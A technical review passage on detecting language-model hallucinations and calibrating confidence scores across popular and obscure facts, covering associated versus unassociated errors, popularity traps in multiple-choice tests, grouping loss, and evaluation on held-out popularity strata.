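Every predictor does well on unassociated errors and badly on associated ones. On associated errors, answer probability and page views are no better than chance. The same contrast appears in Mistral, where the probe at the last token scores 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

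Differences in the activations may explain this. When a model uses what it has learned about a person, the activations at the end of the sentence vary a lot from one person to the next. By layer 25, their average similarity was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. For unassociated errors it was about 0.5. In those cases little information comes from the name, so the activations mostly reflect the wording that all the sentences share. A probe can learn to recognise this common pattern, which associated errors lack.

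Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind but only 28% of the associated kind. It refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those errors only to 33%.

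### Detectable errors in the tail

These results are encouraging for rare facts, because most errors about obscure people are of the kind that predictors detect well. The errors that are hard to detect are concentrated among famous subjects. A system that answers questions only about celebrities could therefore have a lower error rate but make errors that are harder to detect.

But the high AUROC for unassociated errors may overstate how well a predictor would do on long-tail facts alone. Correct answers are mostly about popular people and unassociated errors are mostly about obscure ones, so a predictor can separate them using popularity. Page views alone reach an AUROC of 0.87. This difference in popularity would largely vanish if everyone in the test set were obscure, but the researchers don't report AUROC separately for each popularity group.

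Even a good detector can miss many errors when the language model's accuracy is very low. At one threshold, the study's detector caught 86.7% of unassociated errors and let through 92.5% of correct answers. Suppose these rates held at every level of popularity and the detector let through every associated error. The table shows what would happen to a thousand answers in each group.

| Answers the detector lets through | Lowest popularity | Highest popularity |
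|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 481 |
| Unassociated errors | 125 | 45 |
| Associated errors | 10 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 25% | 72% |

In the lowest group, three quarters of the answers that pass are wrong because there were so many errors to begin with. A developer can deal with this by setting a stricter threshold or correcting the odds for the lower base accuracy. In the highest group, most of the errors that pass are associated ones. A stricter threshold would help little there because it would remove correct answers almost as fast as errors.

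### Popular wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Neither study varies the popularity of the wrong answers while keeping the question fixed. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with 12,210 multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each question, measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, and used three of the wrong answers in each version of the question. The baseline version uses three chosen at random. The "popular trap" uses the three most popular, all of them more popular than the right answer. In the "reverse control", the right answer is meant to be the most popular option.

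On one set of multi-step questions, the average confidence of 22 open models was almost the same whether they chose a popular or an unpopular option. The table groups their answers by the popularity of the chosen option.

| Popularity of the chosen option | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.53 | 46% |
| Medium | 0.57 | 57% |
| High | 0.52 | 3.5% |

The design of the trap produces the collapse in accuracy. When every wrong option is more popular than the right one, the most popular option is never correct and any error goes to a more popular option. The design also explains why 99.8% of errors in the trap went to a more popular option, even on questions the models had answered correctly without options. However, the table does show that the models were as confident in these popular wrong options as in less popular options that were right about half the time.

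Accuracy is a fairer test of whether models choose wrong options because they are popular. Across all 22 models and four datasets, average accuracy was 42.5% in the baseline, 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% in the reverse control, so making the wrong options more popular didn't increase errors on average. Abdallah and colleagues point out that a very famous name with little connection to the question may be easy to rule out, which could hide a real preference for popular names. The reverse control is also weaker than it sounds, because it uses the random options when there aren't enough unpopular ones.

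The paper argues that many errors in the trap can't be due to missing knowledge, because the same model answered 29% of the missed questions correctly in the reverse control. But it also answered 27% of them correctly with random options. Models that are right less than half the time will often switch between right and wrong when the options change, regardless of how popular the options are.

Results from three commercial models are better evidence that the effect is real. On the 874 multi-step questions, accuracy fell from 70.1% in the baseline to 64.5% in the trap condition for OpenAI's o1-mini, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude and Gemini did slightly better in the reverse control than in the baseline. Drops this large on the same questions are unlikely to be chance, so popular wrong options do seem to mislead some capable models,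 though the effect is far smaller than in the headline figures.

Abdallah and colleagues also built a correction that lowers the scores of popular options. It raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%, but the least popular option is always right there. The 7.2-point gain with random options is a better guide to the correction's value elsewhere.

### Fewer errors when the wrong scientist is famous

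A test with a similar format showed the opposite effect. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a career that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten (the correct answer).

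The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 without search, each at a lower and a higher level of reasoning. The models chose the wrong answer on 2.5% to 37.2% of questions. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists in the question, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time, so the difficulty lay in recalling and using the facts.

Hu and colleagues measured fame by combining page views, the length of the Wikipedia article and its number of external links. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of questions. In all eight settings, the models made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest. The table shows three of the settings.

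| Model | Error rate, wrong scientist more famous | Error rate, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, less reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, less reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |

Questions that included a scientist in the top 1% for fame were also easier in every setting. A general preference for famous names would have produced the opposite results.

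The models were still confident in their wrong answers, with average stated confidence ranging from 62 to 93 out of 100. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the average was the same for wrong and right answers. Several detectors that used only an open Llama model's activations or uncertainty had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.66, close to the results for associated hallucinations. The models also made many of the errors when they could correctly answer separate questions about both scientists. This was true of 61% of Claude's errors with less reasoning.

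### How fame can both mislead and help

The difference may lie in which facts the model needs. In Ni and colleagues' questions, the subject is an obscure entity, such as a basketball player, and the answer is a popular one, such as Chicago. Knowing a lot about Chicago doesn't help a model determine whether the player came from there. In the scientist questions, the model can answer by ruling out the wrong candidate, and it is more likely to have learned the relevant fact about someone famous, such as that Einstein won the Nobel Prize.

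Hu and colleagues have some evidence for this from cases where a model knew the relevant fact about only one of the two scientists. In all eight settings, the model made more errors when it lacked the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate than when it lacked the fact about the right one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rates were 46% and 32%, respectively.

The wording of the questions could also favour the less famous scientist. The decisive fact is usually that someone did not do something or did not win a prize. Without that fact, the less famous candidate is a sensible guess, and it is correct whenever the wrong candidate is more famous. The models may therefore be reaching the right answer by using fame as a shortcut. When a model's answers about the two scientists couldn't settle the question, it chose the more famous one between 45% and 50% of the time. In two of the eight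 settings, the share was further below half than chance would explain. This is consistent with the models using fame as a shortcut, but it suggests that the effect is small.

Other studies suggest that the direction of the shortcut depends on the question. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) covers questions about which of two things is larger. In most of its datasets, the more popular item was the larger one well over half the time, so a model that followed popularity would often be right. For atoms, this was true only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen are the best known. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers in 96 categories from 105 models, and the most common answer was the most frequent word in only 14 categories. Potato is a more frequent word than carrot, but it made up only 4 of 828 answers when models had to name a vegetable.

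Hu and colleagues conclude that the scientist errors come from specific associations, such as a link between a person and a prize or a university, which override the decisive fact. The results for films and songs are compatible with this, since confidence in wrong answers followed shared articles more consistently than it followed the answer's own popularity. The conclusion fits less well with the results for the three commercial models, which did worse when the wrong options were popular. But those questions asked for an answer that fits, and a famous name can appear to fit. They rarely asked for someone who lacks an honour.

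One way to test this explanation is to ask which scientist did win a prize, using the same pairs but with the less famous person as the right answer. If models then chose the more famous scientist too often, the original result would be due more to the negative wording than to any resistance to favouring famous people.

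## How held-out popularity strata expose miscalibration

To find out whether a predictor is overconfident on rare facts, a developer has to test it on rare facts separately. A test that pools popular and rare facts can make a predictor look perfectly calibrated when its scores are wrong for both.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of head and tail questions, and the predictor gives every question a score of 0.6. The language model answers 80% of the head questions and 40% of the tail questions correctly. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated on the pooled questions. But the score is 0.2 too low on the head and 0.2 too high on the tail, and pooling cancels the two errors. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a milder case in which confidence scores for a Mistral model's answers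 about birth dates were well calibrated overall but less so for little-known people.

### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

A Brier score has three parts, and the cancelled errors end up in one that a calibration check leaves out. Let S be the predictor's score and let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. C is the share of right answers among all questions with the same score. Q is the true chance of a right answer given everything known about the question, including its popularity. With E for the average over questions,

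E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The left side is the Brier score. On the right, the terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss.

In the example, S and C are both 0.6, so the calibration loss is zero. Q is 0.8 on the head and 0.4 on the tail, each 0.2 away from C, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of the three losses, 0.24. A predictor that assigned 0.8 to head questions and 0.4 to tail questions would lower it to 0.20.

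If the developer tests the tail alone, C becomes 0.4. The calibration loss is then (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04, and the grouping loss is zero. Calibration checks can therefore detect an error that they would miss if the test were not split by popularity.

Murphy and Winkler noticed in 1977 that a forecast can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular cases, as *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) points out, and Kull and Flach later introduced the term grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the same three parts for every proper score, meaning any score on which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true chance. They also show why recalibration can't repair grouping loss. A recalibration rule uses only the old score, so it must give every question that scored 0.6 the same new score. Separating popular facts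 from long-tail ones requires more information, such as popularity.

In practice nobody knows Q for each question, but Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, prove that splitting questions into known groups gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on one half of the tail and 10% on the other. The true grouping loss is then 0.085, but a split into head and tail would find only 0.04, because popularity strata reveal only the differences in accuracy that correlate with popularity.

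Sorting scores into bins can make even a perfect predictor appear to have grouping loss, because the questions in a bin that runs from 0.5 to 1 have different chances of a right answer. Head questions may also have higher scores than tail questions in the same bin. A developer should therefore compare each stratum's accuracy in a bin with that stratum's average score there, not with the middle of the bin.

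### Pooled AUROC and the gap between famous and obscure

A high AUROC on a pooled test doesn't rule out the problem either, because differences in accuracy between popularity strata inflate pooled AUROC, just as differences between relations do. On the same questions as before, a predictor that gives every head question 0.8 and every tail question 0.4 has an AUROC of 0.5 within each stratum but 0.71 overall. If tail accuracy were 20% and the predictor gave every tail question 0.2, its pooled AUROC would be 0.80.

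Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for this, which works for any grouping:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both questions come from the same group. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 40%, λ is 0.42, the AUROC within groups is 0.5 and the AUROC between groups is 0.86.

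Bulut studied whether the start of a model's reasoning reveals if it will solve a maths problem. A reconstruction of a published predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but this fell to 0.496 when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, so the predictor had detected which problems were hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an even wider gap for AI agents. A score based only on how often each task fails had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but 0.5 within tasks because every run of a task gets the same score. This score is an upper limit and not a usable predictor, because it is calculated from the outcomes of the runs it scores.

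Pooling can also change which method looks best. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested confidence scores on four sets of questions involving sound, images and video. One method had the highest AUROC on the pooled questions (0.637), but it scored below another method when the researchers averaged the AUROCs of the four sets (0.602 against 0.610). Its confidence scores were higher on the easier sets, which raised its pooled AUROC.

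Separating famous subjects from obscure ones is still useful, but page views alone can do that. A developer who has trained a probe needs to know whether it can also identify which obscure facts the model knows.

### A protocol for testing on held-out strata

The following test measures what happens when a predictor built on popular facts meets rarer ones.

1. Choose the popularity measure before looking at any scores, and decide whose popularity it measures. PopQA records page views for both the subject and the answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, sorted its questions by the answer's page views, so an obscure player born in Chicago would count as a common fact. Sorting by the subject would put the same question in the tail.
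2. Cut the strata within each relation, for example into thirds. Suppose a model gets 80% of country questions and 40% of director questions right at every level of popularity. If country questions make up three quarters of the head and one quarter of the tail, accuracy falls from 70% to 50% although popularity has no effect.
3. Keep entities disjoint. An entity can fall in the top third for one relation and the middle third for another, so the developer must assign it to one stratum and drop its other questions. Otherwise the predictor may have learned a score for that entity during training. The facts should not overlap either: *Inside-Out* (2025) filtered its 2,000 training questions to remove any knowledge they shared with the test set.
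4. Fit and calibrate the predictor on the head only, using separate questions for each. Set aside a third group of head questions for testing. Every other choice, such as which layer a probe uses, must also depend only on the head.
5. Freeze the predictor, its calibration and the threshold above which the system will show an answer.
6. Test on the reserved head questions and then on each lower stratum, leaving right and wrong answers in their natural proportions.

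The drawback of cutting within relations is that a stratum no longer represents the same level of popularity in every relation. The least-viewed third of countries may get more page views than the most-viewed third of basketball players. The developer should therefore report the range of page views in each stratum for each relation.

An alternative is to use the same cut-offs for everything, as Giordano and Razniewski did with Wikidata statement counts. Their cut-offs put 62% of entities in the low group, 33% in the middle and 5% in the high group. They sampled equally from each group, which gives every group a usable number of questions, but a simple average over the three gives famous entities too much weight. GPT-5.4's recall averages 0.30 across the groups, or 0.26 when each group is weighted by its natural size.

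Freezing the predictor matters because small adjustments on the test set can hide the failure. The study of sound, images and video first rescaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores in the test set, which a developer can't do for questions that haven't arrived yet. When the researchers instead fitted a calibration curve to separate validation questions, the ECEs fell from 0.05–0.63 to 0.007–0.07, so most of the differences between methods had come from the scale of the raw scores. Bulut was the strictest, fixing the features, the model and the criterion for success in advance and using the test questions only once.

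Testing on popular facts can't replace this procedure. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes and chose the layer on TriviaQA, then tested the probes unchanged on PopQA. For a small Gemma 2 model, they also compressed the activations from 2,304 numbers to 64 before training. The compressed probe kept 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. Testing only on TriviaQA would therefore have understated how much the compression hurt the probe on PopQA.

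Moving from TriviaQA to PopQA changes the questions' wording and the relations they cover, as well as the popularity of the facts. Dividing a single set of questions into popularity strata comes much closer to varying popularity alone.

### What to report for each stratum

The central result is the signed overconfidence, because ECE doesn't show whether a predictor is too confident or too cautious on the tail. Pooled ECE can also mislead even when no errors cancel. Zong and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.131 for GPT-5 mini's stated confidence on all of PopQA, but 0.073 on the most popular third and 0.201 on the least popular third.

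A reliability curve plots accuracy against score and shows which scores are overconfident. If the bins have equal width, those at the high scores, where errors matter most, may hold only a handful of tail questions. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, instead used 20 bins with equal numbers of predictions. With such bins, the top bin on the tail may mix high scores with moderate ones, so the developer should also report the range of scores it covers.

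If a probe's AUROC within the stratum matches its AUROC on the head, the miscalibration may come from label shift, and correcting for base accuracy may be enough. But AUROC can also change because the errors are different. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that with two kinds of error, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by their frequency. For Llama 3 8B, the best probe's AUROC was 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated errors. If those figures held at every level of popularity, the probe's overall AUROC would be about 0.86 on the most popular people and 0.93 on the least popular, purely because the mix of errors differs.

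The error rate among answers that pass the frozen threshold matters most to users. It needs to appear next to the number of these answers, because a 40% error rate means little if only five tail answers passed.

All these figures need confidence intervals. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates each figure every time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When a test has several questions about each entity, the bootstrap should draw entities instead of questions, because a model that knows one fact about a person is more likely to know another.

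Repeating a test with different random splits is not a substitute for a bootstrap interval, because it can understate the uncertainty in the result. In the study of sound, images and video, one method's AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across 100 random splits, but its bootstrap interval ran from 0.576 to 0.618.

### Holding out rare relations

A predictor can pass a test on obscure entities and still fail on unusual questions about famous ones. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) examined six collections of facts and found no strong correlation in any of them between an entity's popularity and how common a relation is for that entity. A second test should therefore hold out rare relations and keep the rest of the protocol unchanged.

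| | Common relation | Rare relation |
|---|---|---|
| Famous entity | Fit, calibrate and run the reference test | Test the effect of rare relations |
| Obscure entity | Test the effect of rare entities | Test both together |

The two cells in the top row have roughly the same entity popularity, so comparing them should expose a predictor that relies on familiarity. A predictor that has learned which relations are easy should perform poorly in both cells on the right.

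The main weakness of this design is the small number of relations. PopQA has 16, so holding out a quarter of them leaves four, and one unusually hard relation could determine the result. Having thousands of questions from the same four relations doesn't fix this, so the bootstrap should resample whole relations, which will often give wide intervals. Kissling and colleagues used BEAR, a set of 7,731 facts covering 60 relations, which offers more choice. But BEAR deliberately avoids rare Wikidata entries, so it can't supply the bottom row of the table.

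Rare relations also tend to require different types of answers than common ones. A year, for example, is harder to guess than a country. Matching common and rare relations by answer type would make the comparison fairer.

### Baselines

The simplest baseline always predicts the model's accuracy on the head. On a lower stratum, this baseline is overconfident by the full drop in accuracy, which is 0.60 in the label-shift example. The predictor in that example was overconfident by 0.44, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the drop.

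Some real confidence scores are barely better than a constant score. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, the share of a Mistral model's recommendations that existed fell from 52.1% for users whose target product was popular to 28.2% for those whose target was obscure, but the model's average stated confidence hardly changed.

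A popularity baseline predicts accuracy from page views alone. The developer fits a curve on the head and extends it to the lower strata, which is risky because the relationship may have a different shape there. A second version, fitted on all the strata, isn't a fair comparison because its fit uses tail answers, but it indicates how much of the overconfidence a developer could remove by knowing popularity alone.

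Training a classifier on the text of the question is also worthwhile. Bulut's version used only the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, a few features such as length, and the identity of the model. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on the test problems. Adding signals from the start of the model's reasoning raised this to 0.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *PARALLAX* (2026) treats any AUROC above 0.85 as suspect if it is within 0.05 of a text-only baseline's.

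### Balanced test sets hide the fall in accuracy

Researchers often balance a test set so that it contains as many right answers as wrong ones. This sets the base accuracy to 50% in every stratum, which removes the change in accuracy between popular and long-tail facts that the test is meant to study.

In the label-shift example, the predictor is perfectly calibrated on the head and overconfident by 0.44 on the tail. If the developer balances known and unknown facts within each stratum, the predictor's average score is 0.72 and it appears overconfident by 0.22 in both strata. Popularity would then wrongly appear to make no difference to calibration.

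Bhandari and colleagues kept at most one right and one wrong answer to each question in their test sets. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct, with equal numbers of each case, so that the probe couldn't succeed through cues such as answer length. Their AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA are therefore useful evidence about ranking, but these tests can't measure overconfidence on rare facts.

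Balancing the training set causes a different problem. *HaloProbe* (2026), a paper on invented objects in image captions, notes that a classifier trained on balanced classes learns probabilities that assume the classes are equally common. If a developer balances head answers that were 80% correct, the predictor's scores will be too low on the head and closer to the truth on the tail, even though the predictor has learned nothing about rare facts. Calibrating on unbalanced head answers after training solves this.

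Other training sets are unbalanced in a way that doesn't match their use. Huang and Lane found that 96% of PsiloQA's training examples contained made-up content, which explains why it flagged too much text where such content was rare.

### AUROC when few answers are right

Suppose a tail stratum has 200 questions and the model answers ten of them (5%) correctly. Each right answer accounts for a tenth of the AUROC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers it by 0.10. If the measured AUROC is 0.75, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.93, so the predictor could be nearly useless or excellent.

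Getting a hundred right answers would take 2,000 questions and narrow the interval to about 0.69 to 0.81. When there isn't enough data, it is better to leave the result out. The study of product recommendations did this for the least popular films on MovieLens, because too few users fell into those groups.

Overconfidence is much easier to measure than the ability to rank answers. With the same 200 questions, the standard error of the accuracy is only 1.5 percentage points. A developer can therefore show that a predictor is overconfident on a very hard stratum with far fewer questions than it takes to tell whether it can rank the answers there.

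### Low calibration error from a useless score

A predictor that gives every answer in a stratum the same confidence, equal to the stratum's accuracy, has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE can therefore be misleading when a developer recalibrates on tail answers and then reports ECE on the same stratum.

Real scores can also combine a low ECE with an AUROC near chance. In the study of sound, images and video, a Gemini model rated its confidence on a five-level scale. After calibration, these ratings had an ECE of 0.009, among the best of any method, but their AUROC was 0.53.

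The Brier score helps here if the developer compares it with the score of a constant prediction. Always predicting a stratum's accuracy, a, gives a Brier score of a(1 − a). At 5% accuracy this is 0.0475, so a predictor that scores 0.047 is hardly better.

Chance also inflates ECE when there are few questions. Suppose every score is 0.05, the model's true accuracy is 5%, and the developer splits 200 questions at random into ten bins of 20. A bin will have one right answer on average, but many bins will have none and others two or three. The average ECE would be about 0.036, even though the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

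### Ambiguous names, incomplete answer keys and refusals

Some apparent overconfidence comes from responses wrongly graded as errors. Obscure people often share a name with someone else, so a model may respond with a request to clarify which person is meant. Bhandari and colleagues found that these requests were much more common on PopQA than on TriviaQA, and their automatic matching counted every one as a wrong answer.

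Answer keys can also be incomplete, as with the key that listed only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by accepting any of the listed answers and using a separate language model to recognise alternative names, such as William Henry Gates III for Bill Gates. They checked 50 gradings by hand and found no mistakes, but an error rate of up to about 6% could plausibly produce the same result.

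Grading errors affect the head and the tail differently. A grader that rejects 20% of correct answers lowers measured accuracy from 80% to 64% on the head, but only from 5% to 4% on a very hard stratum. A grader that accepts 3% of wrong answers raises measured accuracy on that hard stratum from 5% to 7.9%, and more than a third of the answers it marks as correct are wrong. This could badly distort the AUROC. A developer should therefore hand-check answers from each stratum separately, including some that the grader accepted.

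Refusals need their own label because they are neither right nor wrong. Sometimes they have nothing to do with knowledge. The Mixtral model, for example, declined to give birth dates for privacy reasons, so Chen and colleagues reported no birth-date result for it. Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each "I don't know". With their full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of PopQA questions at the first attempt. Its accuracy was 64% on those questions, 45% on all questions with its best guesses included, and 36% if every refusal counted as an error. An average score of 0.5 would be underconfident by the first measure and overconfident by the other two, so before fitting the predictor, the developer has to decide which accuracy it should match.

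## Confidence scores compared across popularity groups

Most studies that compare confidence scores for famous and obscure subjects calibrate the scores on a mixture of both and test them on the same kind of mixture. These studies can show whether a score is too high on rare facts and how well rare examples help to correct it. Only a few results show what happens when the calibration data lacks rare examples.

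### Birth dates, founders and composers

Chen and colleagues provided an early demonstration in 2024, using Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models. They tested three kinds of fact from YAGO, a large database: people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of pieces of music. They took about 10,000 facts of each kind and used a template to turn each fact into a question, such as "Who founded the business Microsoft?" For birth dates, the model had to give only the year. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages that link to it.

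They compared two confidence scores. For stated probability, they asked the model for several guesses, each with a probability, and kept the guess with the highest probability. For agreement among samples, they used SelfCheckGPT, in which the model answers the question once and then several more times, and a separate classifier estimates how strongly each later answer contradicts the first. The score is one minus the average of these estimates.

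On birth dates, the pooled calibration curve for Mistral 7B's agreement scores lay close to the diagonal, where score and accuracy are equal. When Chen and colleagues split the people by number of links, the curve for little-known people fell below the diagonal. Nationality made a bigger difference. The scores were fairly well calibrated for American and French people but very badly for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Link counts may be a poorer guide than nationality to how often a person appears in the model's training text. If that text is mostly in English, an Indian politician may appear in it less often than an American politician with the same number of links.

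When they combined the three relations and split the subjects into eight popularity groups, scores again tended to be too high for obscure subjects compared with popular ones. The study shows this only in plots, so it is hard to say how many points of overconfidence are due to popularity.

Stated probability was much worse overall. On birth dates, Mistral 7B's stated probabilities had a calibration loss of 139, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.83 between the stated probability and the accuracy. The model was already this confident and nearly always wrong, so it had little room to do worse on rare people. The gap is the square root of the loss divided by 200, because Chen and colleagues multiply their losses by 100 and count each error twice. Some of their Brier scores exceed 100, which is possible only if they add the squared errors for "right" and "wrong".

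### A separate calibration for each group

The usual repair is isotonic regression, which fits a curve from score to accuracy that can rise or stay level but never fall. Since a single curve can't correct famous and obscure subjects differently, Chen and colleagues fitted several:

1. They ran each question through the model and took its embedding, a list of numbers from the last layer.
2. They trained a decision tree on these embeddings. The tree splits the questions repeatedly, so that each group contains questions with similar errors in their scores. They stopped at eight groups.
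3. They fitted a separate isotonic regression to each group. A new question passes through the tree and gets its group's curve.

The tree doesn't use popularity data, so the method also works for subjects that are missing from the database. The table shows the losses, on the study's scale, with no calibration, with a single curve and with a curve for each group.

| Model, score and relation | Brier score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
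|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, agreement, composers | 24.17, 20.27, 18.98 | 3.84, 0.18, 0.13 | 0.95, 1.14, 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B, stated, composers | 128.47, 34.10, 26.61 | 94.66, 0.04, 0.17 | 9.55, 9.13, 0.89 |
| Llama 7B, agreement, composers | 58.67, 33.94, 27.06 | 25.56, 0.16, 0.45 | 4.67, 8.83, 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B, agreement, birth dates | 11.43, 10.25, 10.21 | 1.34, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.21, 0.01, 0.00 |

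In the first row, a single curve removes nearly all the calibration loss, but the grouping loss (the error hidden among questions with the same score) rises from 0.95 to 1.14. This can happen because isotonic regression often gives neighbouring scores the same new value, which pools more questions that differ in difficulty. Separate curves reduce the estimated grouping loss to zero, but the estimate is only a lower bound, so some differences may remain undetected.

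Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from the single curve. Separate curves lowered the score by up to a further 22% on composers, but by no more than about 3% on founders.

Chen and colleagues fitted the tree and the curves on a random half of their questions and tested them on the other half, so the fitting data included examples of obscure subjects. They found that such examples help, but they didn't test how the method handles obscure subjects without them. A question unlike any in the fitting data would still be placed in one of the eight groups and get that group's curve, even if the curve didn't suit it.

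The method also needs plenty of data. On four other sets of at most 1,000 questions each, separate curves always gave a higher calibration loss than a single curve. The Brier score also got worse on the two open-ended sets. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method suits questions about entities better than open-ended ones. But if they split these sets in the same way, each group had only about 60 questions for fitting, which could explain much of the drop in performance.

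### Multicalibration

Eight separate groups are easy to calibrate one at a time, but when groups overlap, correcting the scores for one can worsen calibration in another. A question about a little-known Indian composer, for example, could belong to the groups for obscure subjects, Indian people and music. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration, a method designed for overlapping groups. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, as well as overall.

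For a group g, let K(g) be the average, over the questions in the group, of

(accuracy in g at the question's score − the score)²

The scores are multicalibrated to a tolerance α if, for every group on the list,

(share of all questions that are in g) × K(g) < α

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Round every score to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, measure the gap between the score and the accuracy. Square it and weight it by the number of questions involved.
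3. Find the combination with the largest result and shift its scores by the gap.
4. Repeat until every group meets the tolerance.

Each shift lowers the Brier score on the calibration data, and the process always ends. But some combinations contain very few questions, so the algorithm can fit noise. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by correcting larger sets, such as all of a group's questions with scores of 0.3 or less.

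The tolerance is looser for smaller groups. With α at 0.001, a group that makes up half the questions can have a typical gap of at most about 0.04, while a group that makes up 1% can have a typical gap of up to 0.32. A developer who wants a tight guarantee for very rare facts therefore has to include plenty of them in the calibration data.

Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering question embeddings and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. A developer could add popularity groups, but would have to define every group before fitting the scores. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024), which calibrates within groups of question–answer pairs, acknowledges that a fixed set of groups may be too limited because the range of possible questions and answers can keep growing.

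Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, measured how poorly confidence scores can fit some groups when they are calibrated on all groups together. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people and scored each claim by how often it recurred in the model's other biographies of the same person. They formed 77 overlapping groups from details such as sex. After pooled calibration, the typical gap between score and accuracy for Llama was 0.015 overall but 0.24 in the worst group. Using the groups in the calibration reduced the worst gap to 0.08 and slightly improved the overall result.

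The worst of 77 groups will look bad partly by chance, especially if it is small. But the same groups did much better after multicalibration, so most of the error was probably real. The people came from a set of real Google searches, which probably leaves out many of the most obscure people. Liu and Wu also split them at random.

### Calibrating on other unfamiliar questions

A developer with no examples of the rare facts users will ask about may still have other kinds of unfamiliar questions. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested whether such questions help with calibration in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They used BERT, which is tiny by today's standards, to pick answers out of a passage supplied with each question. The study therefore concerns unfamiliar text rather than rare facts recalled from memory, but the calibration problem is similar.

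They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then trained a calibrator to predict whether each answer was right, using the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained the calibrator on 1,600 new SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a second dataset. The test combined equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from a third dataset, which they had not used to train BERT or the calibrator. They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the second and third datasets from a list of five.

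The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right.

| Score used to decide when to answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| BERT's highest probability | 48.2% |
| The same, after also training BERT on the second dataset | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

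The calibrator gained 7.8 points, of which 2.4 came from the unfamiliar examples and the other 5.4 from having a trained calibrator at all.

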